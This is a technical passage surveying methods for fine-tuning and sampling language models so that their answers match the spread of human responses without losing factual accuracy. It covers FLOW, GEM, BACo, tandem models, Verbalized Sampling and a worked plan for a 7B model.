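A developer without suitable text for replay can change the weights of the training examples instead. Sanyal, Prairie and colleagues (2025), in *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting*, give each example i the weight

wᵢ = exp(−ℓᵢ/τ)

where ℓᵢ is the original model's loss on the example and τ is the median of these losses. An example with the median loss gets a weight of 0.37, and one with three times that loss gets 0.05. Surprising examples, which would push the model furthest from its starting point, therefore count for less. The researchers call the method FLOW and compute the weights only once, before training.

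They tested it by training two pre-trained models on 395,000 mathematics problems. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, measures the new skill, while MMLU and the programming test MBPP measure how well the models kept their earlier abilities.

| Training | Gemma 2 2B: MMLU | MBPP | GSM8K | Llama 3.2 3B: MMLU | MBPP | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 28.4% | 24.5% | 54.3% | 38.0% | 26.0% |
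| Ordinary fine-tuning | 45.6% | 16.8% | 63.4% | 45.3% | 17.8% | 67.0% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 44.3% | 25.8% | 60.4% | 51.0% | 34.0% | 63.8% |
| Penalty on weight changes | 48.4% | 24.8% | 62.9% | 51.3% | 33.6% | 66.9% |
| Average of old and new weights | 50.1% | 25.6% | 53.3% | 53.3% | 34.6% | 57.0% |
| FLOW | 49.3% | 26.8% | 62.6% | 51.9% | 36.0% | 65.6% |

FLOW prevented most of the losses, though its GSM8K score was about one point lower. It also combines with other methods. Adding it to LoRA raised Gemma's MMLU score from 44.3% to 47.7% and its GSM8K score from 60.4% to 61.5%.

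However, FLOW would work against the purpose of training on varied human answers, because the answers that have a high loss under the original model are the ones it gives too rarely. For a one-word answer, ℓ is −log p₀(w), so the weight equals p₀(w) raised to the power 1/τ. For the same three answers as before, with τ = 2.5, weighting would change their shares of the training data from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.76, 0.17 and 0.07. Sanyal and colleagues did not test variability, so this is a prediction from the formula.

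In principle, the developer can avoid this problem by computing one weight per prompt, from the average loss over all its answers, and applying it to every answer. Each answer's share within a prompt then stays the same as in the human data. Open-ended prompts would still count for less, because their average loss is higher even for a model that matches people perfectly. Subtracting the entropy of the human answers from the average loss would correct for that.

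### Preserving spread during instruction tuning

Developers who carry out the instruction tuning themselves can try to keep a model's variety from shrinking in the first place. Springer and colleagues separate the choice of what to write about from the writing itself:

p(y | x) = Σ R(z | x) Q(y | x, z), summed over z

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and z is a short list of tags, such as a topic, a location and the people involved. The aim is to preserve R, the varied choice of tags learned in pre-training, and to use the instruction data only to learn Q, the way to write a good response.

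The researchers pre-trained models on documents with tags before each passage. During instruction tuning, they placed tags between the prompt and the response but left them out of the loss, so the training did not directly change how the model chooses tags. When the model gets a prompt, it writes its own tags, then a response that fits them. For one story, a model wrote tags for Baghdad and a man named Mir Hussein, while the ordinary version wrote about a girl named Alice.

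For a model with 2.5 billion weights, the entropy of story features was 8.56 after pre-training, 6.88 after ordinary instruction tuning and 8.30 with this method, which closed about 85% of the entropy gap left by ordinary tuning. The method's average accuracy on nine tests of knowledge and reasoning was 62.3%, compared with 62.4% after ordinary tuning, and its accuracy on GSM8K was 36.4%, compared with 35.4%.

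The main obstacle is that the method needs the tags during pre-training. When Springer and colleagues used them only during instruction tuning, most of the benefit disappeared, so the method does little for someone who starts from a released 7B model. Leaving out the tags when the model generated text also removed most of the gain. The study tested variety and accuracy together, but not whether the model gave each answer as often as people do.

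A method that needs no special pre-training comes from Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*. Ordinary cross-entropy keeps raising the probability of the training answer until it reaches 1. Their loss, called GEM, eases off earlier. For a training answer y, it is

L_GEM = −log q(y) + Σ q_β(w) log q(w)

where q_β is a copy of the model's distribution sharpened to temperature β, which the calculation of each update treats as fixed. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* proves that this gives the same updates as cross-entropy on the sharpened distribution. With β = 0.7, a model that gives the training answer a probability of 0.90 and one alternative 0.10 has a sharpened probability of 0.96 for that answer. The remaining push is then 0.04 instead of 0.10.

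Six models wrote more varied stories after training with the GEM loss than with cross-entropy, according to *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*. On a scale from 0 to 100, stories for the same prompt overlapped in wording by 11.5 to 14.3 with GEM and 22.3 to 24.8 with cross-entropy. Accuracy on ARC and MMLU stayed about the same with GEM, but λ-PR, another loss meant to increase variety, consistently lowered it.

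The study also measures how often a single sampled solution to a mathematics problem is correct, which is closer to sampled accuracy. Averaged over three models and three sets of problems, this share was 1.5 points higher with GEM than with cross-entropy, and 2.5 points lower with TOFU, the more diverse alternative. In TOFU's worst case, it fell from 60.1% to 46.8%, even though the chance that at least one of several solutions was correct rose from 81.7% to 88.0%. Gains in the chance of at least one correct solution therefore don't help a developer who needs every answer to be right.

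GEM is less suitable for training on many human answers. Its loss is lowest when the sharpened distribution matches the human one, so the model's own distribution ends up too flat. If people's answers had shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the model would learn 0.45, 0.31 and 0.24. If 90% of people answered a question correctly and the rest all gave the same wrong answer, the model would be right only 82% of the time. Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 would restore the human shares, but the multi-label loss produces them directly. GEM fits better at the instruction-tuning stage, before training on human answers.

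### A worked plan for a 7B model

The plan below is an example for a model that must complete open-ended prompts as people do and also answer factual questions. The adapter settings come from Groot and colleagues, and the replay weight and batch sizes from Shi and colleagues, but neither group tested them together.

| Choice | Setting |
|---|---|
| Starting model | Instruction-tuned, 7 billion weights |
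| Adapter | LoRA of rank 8, learning rate 0.0001 |
| Human answers | 1,900 open-ended prompts with 16 answers each, about 30,000 examples |
| Marker | "Answer as a typical person would", on the human answers only |
| Replay | The original model's answers to 4,800 factual questions it gets right and 4,800 general instructions with settled answers |
| Each update | 32 human answers and 32 replayed answers |
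| Loss | Cross-entropy on the human answers plus 0.25 times the average KL(p₀‖q) on the replayed answers |

One pass through the human answers takes about 950 updates. Sixteen answers per prompt were enough for GPT-2, but Mistral may need more. The KL term needs little extra memory because switching off the adapter restores the original model, so no second copy is necessary. Some of the factual questions should include the contrasting prompts described earlier, such as "Give the correct answer".

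Before training, the developer sets aside 200 open-ended prompts with about 40 human answers each and 600 factual questions, none of which appear in the training data. The developer also reserves a second set of the same size for the end. Every 100 updates, the developer draws 40 answers to each prompt in the first set at temperature 1. The open-ended prompts carry the marker and the factual questions do not.

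The stopping rule has two thresholds:

- **TVD ceiling:** 0.53 or lower on the open-ended prompts. This lies between the 0.56 that Mistral reached with the most common guesses and the 0.50 it reached with all of them, so learning people's favourite words alone should not be enough.
- **Accuracy floor:** sampled accuracy no more than 3 points below the untuned model's.

If the change in hit rate has a standard deviation of 30 points across the 600 questions, the standard error of the average change is 1.2 points, small enough to detect a 3-point loss.

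Training ends at the first check that meets both thresholds. It also ends if accuracy is below the floor at two checks in a row. The developer then starts again with more factual questions in the replay or a higher KL weight. If accuracy stays at or above the floor but TVD stops falling while still above the ceiling, the developer first tries a lower KL weight. The table applies the rule to two invented runs in which the untuned model's accuracy is 60%, so the floor is 57%.

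| Updates | TVD without replay | Accuracy without replay | TVD with replay | Accuracy with replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 60% | 0.81 | 60% |
| 100 | 0.68 | 52% | 0.70 | 59% |
| 200 | 0.60 | 41% | 0.63 | 59% |
| 300 | stopped | stopped | 0.57 | 58% |
| 400 | stopped | stopped | 0.52 | 58% |

The run without replay ends after 200 updates because it has missed the floor twice. The run with replay continues to 400 updates, where it meets both thresholds. The developer then tests that version once on the untouched set, since choosing among several checks tends to favor one with lucky scores. This final test should include greedy accuracy and several rewordings of the factual questions, in case a rewording triggers the typical-answer behavior.

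## Combining variability and accuracy when the model is used

An operator who cannot retrain a model can still change how it produces answers. Some methods classify prompts as factual or open-ended and handle each kind differently. Others combine two models, or have one model write out a probability distribution over answers and use ordinary software to sample from it.

### Temperature by type of question

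The simplest method uses a low temperature for factual questions and a temperature of 1 for open-ended prompts. If a model gives answer w a probability of q(w), sampling at temperature T changes that probability to

q_T(w) = q(w)^(1/T) / Σ q(v)^(1/T)

where the sum covers every possible answer v. (For answers of several tokens, the software applies the formula at each token.) This is how a temperature of 0.5 turns the ATP example's 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 into 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The exponent is 2, so the formula squares the probabilities and divides the squares by their sum, 0.46.

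If the top answer is correct, sampled accuracy rises from 60% to 78% and approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero. But if the correct answer is the one that started at 0.3, accuracy falls from 30% to 20% and then towards zero. The gains can still outweigh the losses over many questions. In Gekhman and colleagues' tests, Gemma 2 9B was right twice as often with greedy decoding as with one random draw.

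The method also depends on sorting the questions correctly. The developer of a survey tool knows which items are factual, but a chat service needs a classifier to sort each prompt. Suppose the model's top answer is always correct and has a probability of 0.6. If the classifier labels 10% of factual questions as open-ended, and the software samples answers to those and answers the rest greedily, accuracy on factual questions is 96%. Labeling an open-ended prompt as factual removes variety. If the model always answers "are" to the rumblings prompt, its TVD from the readers is 0.82.

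Adjusting the sampling temperature cannot replace tuning a model for variety. Sorensen and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.5 to 10, and their spectrum-tuned models produced the most distinct valid answers even when each model was run at its best temperature.

### Switching between two models

A low temperature does not help if fine-tuning has made a wrong answer the most likely one. The operator can instead send factual questions to the original model and open-ended prompts to the tuned one, for example by turning off a low-rank adapter for factual questions. A correctly sorted factual question then gets the same answer as before fine-tuning.

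If a share e of factual questions goes to the tuned model by mistake, the overall accuracy is

(1 − e) × original accuracy + e × tuned accuracy

Groot and colleagues' Mistral model was 59% accurate before training and 12.7% after multi-label fine-tuning. If the classifier sent 5% of factual questions to the fine-tuned model by mistake, the two models together would be 56.7% accurate, and if it sent 20%, they would be 49.7% accurate. By the same calculation, sending 10% of open-ended prompts to the original model would raise the average TVD only from 0.50 to 0.53. These figures assume that missorted prompts are typical, which may be optimistic, since prompts the classifier missorts may also be unusual in other ways.

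This differs from Ziaei's mixture, which chose a model without using the question. It resembles training with a prompt marker, except that the sorting happens outside the model. Neither approach suits a prompt that needs both variety and accuracy, such as one where a simulated user must describe a coding problem in their own words without changing the facts.

### Choosing a model word by word

*Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces BACo, a method that runs a pre-trained model alongside its instruction-tuned version and switches between them within a single answer. A set of rules called a router determines which model generates the next word.

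In the best-performing router, the instruction-tuned model writes punctuation and formatting. For other words, the pre-trained model writes the next word if the probability of its most likely next token is below a threshold, and otherwise the instruction-tuned model does. With a threshold of 0.5, the pre-trained model would probably write the destination after "For a summer trip, I suggest", where many places are plausible, and the instruction-tuned model would probably write the word after "The capital of France is". With a higher threshold, the pre-trained model writes more of the words.

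BACo treats uncertainty in the pre-trained model as a sign that several next words are valid, but a model can also be uncertain because it hasn't learned a fact. Suppose the correct answer is "mitochondrion", and the pre-trained model gives it a probability of 0.4 while the instruction-tuned model gives it 0.9. With a threshold of 0.5, BACo samples the word from the pre-trained model, and the chance of a correct answer drops from 90% to 40%.

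In BACo, the instruction-tuned model always writes the first token, and the router can switch models only after a complete word, so a one-word answer comes entirely from the instruction-tuned model. This preserves accuracy on the ATP prompt but adds no variety on the rumblings prompt. In its published form, BACo is therefore unsuitable for a task like Provo.

BACo did well on longer answers. Wang and colleagues tested it on instructions, conversations and stories, varying each method's settings and plotting diversity against quality. The area under the curve, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.40 for BACo, 0.26 for the strongest rival and 0.19 for the instruction-tuned model at different temperatures. The paper reports a joint gain of 21.3% in diversity and quality. Four expert annotators also preferred BACo to the instruction-tuned model. On one set of prompts, they rated its quality 4.04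 out of 5, compared with 2.83, and judged its answers more diverse in 79% of comparisons.

Other results are less favorable. With OLMo 2 models, BACo's area was 0.24, below the rival method's 0.28. On one benchmark, switching at random gave an area of 0.45, close to the best router's 0.47, although more of its variety was in wording than in meaning. None of the measures compares the model's answers with how often people give those answers.

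The evidence on accuracy comes from school mathematics problems and instructions that software can check. BACo's outputs were more diverse than the instruction-tuned model's at similar accuracy. But for mathematics, Wang and colleagues highlight a 90% chance that at least one of ten solutions is correct, which is much easier to achieve than getting each one right. They did not test factual questions. The prototype took 22.9 seconds per answer, compared with 9.8 for the instruction-tuned model alone, and used almost twice as much memory.

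### Letting one model propose and another select

The tandem models of Kang and colleagues combine the same two kinds of model at the level of whole utterances. The pre-trained model writes several candidates for what a person might say next, and the instruction-tuned model, acting as a supervisor, selects one:

û = the candidate u with the highest score s(u, c)

Here c is the conversation so far. The supervisor can reject candidates but never rewrites them, so the wording remains the pre-trained model's.

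Kang and colleagues compared simulated and human utterances in three collections using MAUVE, a score that reaches 1 when two sets of texts are indistinguishable. Pre-trained models scored 0.95 to 0.97, the tandem scored almost the same, and instruction-tuned models scored substantially lower. The tandem best matched the order in which people perform acts such as making a request or giving information. For sequences of three such acts, its Jensen-Shannon divergence from the human sequences was 0.28, compared with 0.32 to 0.39 for six single models. Its replies to a given Reddit conversation were nearly as varied as those of the pre-trained models.

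With short answers, however, always choosing the highest-scoring candidate could distort the frequencies. Suppose the pre-trained model gives three answers with shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the supervisor always scores the third highest. With eight candidates, the third answer would appear at least once, and therefore be chosen, 83% of the time (1 − 0.8⁸). A supervisor that only removed invalid answers and then picked one of the remaining candidates at random would preserve the relative shares of the valid answers.

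Selection could help on factual questions. If the pre-trained model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.3, a supervisor that picked a correct candidate out of eight whenever there was one would raise accuracy from 30% to 94%. Kang and colleagues did not test this, and a supervisor that shared the pre-trained model's mistakes would gain much less.

Kang and colleagues are also exploring a supervisor that reproduces human ignorance. It would estimate the probability that a person with a given background knows a fact and, with that probability, accept an answer that uses the fact. If 70% of such people could complete the ATP prompt, the supervisor would accept "mitochondrion" 70% of the time. The other 30% of the time, it would have the pre-trained model answer again without using the fact. They say that pre-trained models already make many typical human errors, but usually less often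 than people do.

### Stating a distribution and drawing from it

A model can also write out a probability for each answer, and ordinary software can then pick an answer at random using those probabilities. If the model gives 70% for A and 30% for B, a program generates a random number between 0 and 1 and returns A if the number is below 0.7 and B otherwise. One call to the model is enough for any number of draws.

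Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, show why this can work better than asking the model to draw at random itself. They gave GPT-4o a target distribution and asked for one random outcome per call, at temperature 1. For each of five uneven distributions, the model gave the same answer in at least 98% of 200 calls, averaging above 99% across the five. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of calls. When told not to pick 42, it chose 37 most often.

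Changing the temperature could not repair this. Temperature divides the difference d between the scores of two answers, so restoring a 70/30 split requires

T = d / ln(0.7/0.3)

On some targets d exceeded 14, which would require a temperature of about 17, but the service allowed at most 2. At a temperature of 2, an answer with a log-probability 14 below the top answer's would still appear less than once in 1,000 draws.

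Jang and colleagues also tried seven changes to the sampling prompt, including giving examples and having the model work through a sampling procedure step by step. The average TVD from the targets stayed between 0.43 and 0.52. When they asked the model to describe the distribution instead of sampling from it, the average fell to 0.03. This test was easy because the model only had to repeat the distribution stated in the prompt.

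Opinion surveys are a harder test, because the model has to know how people answer. On 100 questions, Jang and colleagues first had GPT-4o answer as 100 different simulated respondents. The average TVD between these answers and those of real Americans was 0.46. Asking once for the distribution instead reduced it to 0.22, and this approach still did better when the simulated respondents matched the real ones demographically. For applications that need separate respondents, changing the order of the options and the wording of the question between calls cut the TVD by 21% at no extra cost.

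Simulating respondents individually matters because a person's answers to different questions are related. If the model outputs one distribution for a question on taxes and another for a question on welfare, and software draws from each separately, the answers to each question may have the right frequencies, but the pairs will not resemble real people's opinions. To capture how the answers are related, the model would have to output a joint distribution, whose size grows quickly with the number of questions.

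The failure to sample is worse on some prompts than on others. Groot and colleagues' Mistral gave fairly varied guesses on the Provo passages even before training, although those guesses matched the readers poorly. An operator should therefore sample several answers to each actual prompt before assuming that the model always gives the same one.

### Verbalized Sampling and factual accuracy

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to jokes, stories and dialogue as well as short answers. For example, the prompt asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of a single joke. The software can then draw one joke according to those probabilities or use all five.

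They trace part of the lack of variety in ordinary answers to the people who rate responses for training. In 6,874 pairs of responses with equal correctness ratings, raters tended to prefer the one that a pre-trained model found more probable. If α is the strength of this preference and β is the weight of the KL penalty in training, then among equally good responses the tuned model's probabilities become proportional to

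p₀(y)^γ, with γ = 1 + α/β

where p₀ is the pre-trained model's distribution. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.3, γ is 3, which has the same effect as a temperature of one third. Shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. Raising the temperature to 3 would restore the original shares, but it would also weaken the model's preference for better responses over worse ones. Asking for a distribution avoids that side effect.

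In creative writing, Verbalized Sampling raised diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times that of ordinary prompts. Zhang and colleagues also asked eight models 40 questions with many correct answers, such as "Name a US state". With Verbalized Sampling, 100 answers covered 67% of the correct answers on average, compared with 10% for ordinary prompts. The share of answers that were correct fell from almost 100% to 96%.

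Most of that gain came from asking for several answers at once. Prompting for a plain list, without probabilities, produced 64% of the correct answers. In a separate comparison, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that Verbalized Sampling did about as well as asking for all the answers, or worse. With up to 100 answers per question, GPT-4o covered 87% of the valid ones when it stated probabilities and 93% when it did not. For a small Llama model, the figures were 94% and 92%.

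Stated probabilities matter more when answers must occur at particular rates, because a plain list weights every answer equally. For American states, the KL divergence from the frequency of their names in web text was about 0.13 with stated probabilities and 0.44 with a list. Web text is not a sample of people's answers, though.

A test on charity conversations did use human data. Models played people deciding how much to donate, and the researchers measured the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of simulated and real donations. The gap averaged 0.39 with ordinary prompts and 0.20 with the better version of Verbalized Sampling. Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on human conversations, had a gap of 0.12. Of the nine prompted models, only DeepSeek-R1 did as well, at 0.11.

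Zhang and colleagues also checked accuracy on 300 short factual questions from the SimpleQA dataset. They collected five answers per question from each of nine models. The table's first results column is based on the answer with the highest stated probability, or on the first answer if the prompt did not ask for probabilities.

| Prompt | Top answer correct | At least one of five correct |
|---|---|---|
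| Ordinary question | 31.0% | 43.0% |
| Ordinary question with step-by-step reasoning | 34.2% | 47.3% |
| List of answers | 31.3% | 43.8% |
| Answers with probabilities | 32.9% | 44.8% |
| Answers with probabilities and step-by-step reasoning | 34.8% | 48.5% |

Asking for probabilities did not reduce the average accuracy of the top answer. Accuracy rose more with step-by-step reasoning, which helped almost as much when models were not asked for probabilities. Results varied more for individual models. With the basic version, accuracy fell from 41.6% to 38.1% for one Qwen model and rose from 18.3% to 25.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

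The test does not measure how accurate a model is when its answers are sampled. If a model gives the correct answer a stated probability of 0.6, the test counts the question as fully correct, but software drawing from the stated distribution would be right only 60% of the time. If the five answers to a single-answer question all differ, picking one at random would be right at most 20% of the time, because only one can be correct. Software should therefore take the top answer to a factual question and draw at random only when the prompt is open-ended.

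### Cost and the effect of sorting mistakes

The table compares the methods when they treat a factual question as an open-ended prompt. BACo has no separate sorting step, so its entry describes what happens when the pre-trained model is uncertain about a factual question.

| Method | Extra cost | Effect of the mistake | Evidence on single-answer questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature by question type | Sorting the prompts | Accuracy falls from the low-temperature level to that at temperature 1 | Comparisons of greedy and sampled answers, without a sorter |
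| Switching an adapter on or off | Sorting, plus a small adapter | The tuned model answers, with any loss of accuracy from training | Only separate results for the original and tuned models |
| BACo | 2.3 times the time and nearly twice the memory | The pre-trained model may write the key word, unless it comes first | Mathematics and checkable instructions, but no factual questions |
| Tandem model | Several candidates and a supervisor | The supervisor may still select the correct answer | None |
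| Stated distribution or Verbalized Sampling | A longer answer, but fewer calls for many draws | Software may draw a wrong answer from the list | 300 factual questions, scored on the top answer |

For short answers from a hosted model, asking the model to state a distribution is the cheapest option and has the most direct evidence. The prompt can also specify whose answers to describe. Asking "What share of adults would give each answer?" should elicit common mistakes, while asking "What is the correct answer?" should not. An operator who already has a tuned adapter can switch it off for factual questions if a classifier can reliably identify them. BACo and tandem models are better suited to longer text, where listing every possible response would be impractical.

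### Whether separate models are needed

Sorensen and colleagues suggest that giving the best single answer in a chat may conflict so fundamentally with matching distributions that developers need a specialised model for each. An operator would then choose between the models for each use, or combine their strengths when generating answers. The paper's main results fit this view, since none of its models matched the target distributions closely while being as accurate as an instruction-tuned model.

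One of the Spectrum Tuning paper's own experiments makes the conflict between variability and accuracy look less fundamental. Spectrum Tuning worked nearly as well on instruction-tuned models as on pre-trained ones. With only a task description in the prompt, 100 draws from the instruction-tuned models contained 33 different valid answers on average after Spectrum Tuning, compared with 12 before it and 37 for the versions built from pre-trained models. However, the paper does not report how accurate the versions built from instruction-tuned models were.

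Jang and colleagues' survey results also suggest that an instruction-tuned model can use the same weights to state a distribution for one prompt and answer a factual question for another. Its accuracy on ordinary questions stays the same because this approach involves no retraining.

Whether to use separate models depends on how much accuracy a single tuned model loses. Suppose a classifier misclassifies 5% of prompts of each kind. For Groot and colleagues' Mistral, switching between the original and tuned versions would recover about 44 of the 46 accuracy points lost in tuning and raise the average TVD by about 0.016. If better training had limited the loss to 2 points, switching would recover only 1.9 points for the same increase in TVD, and the operator would still have to maintain the classifier.
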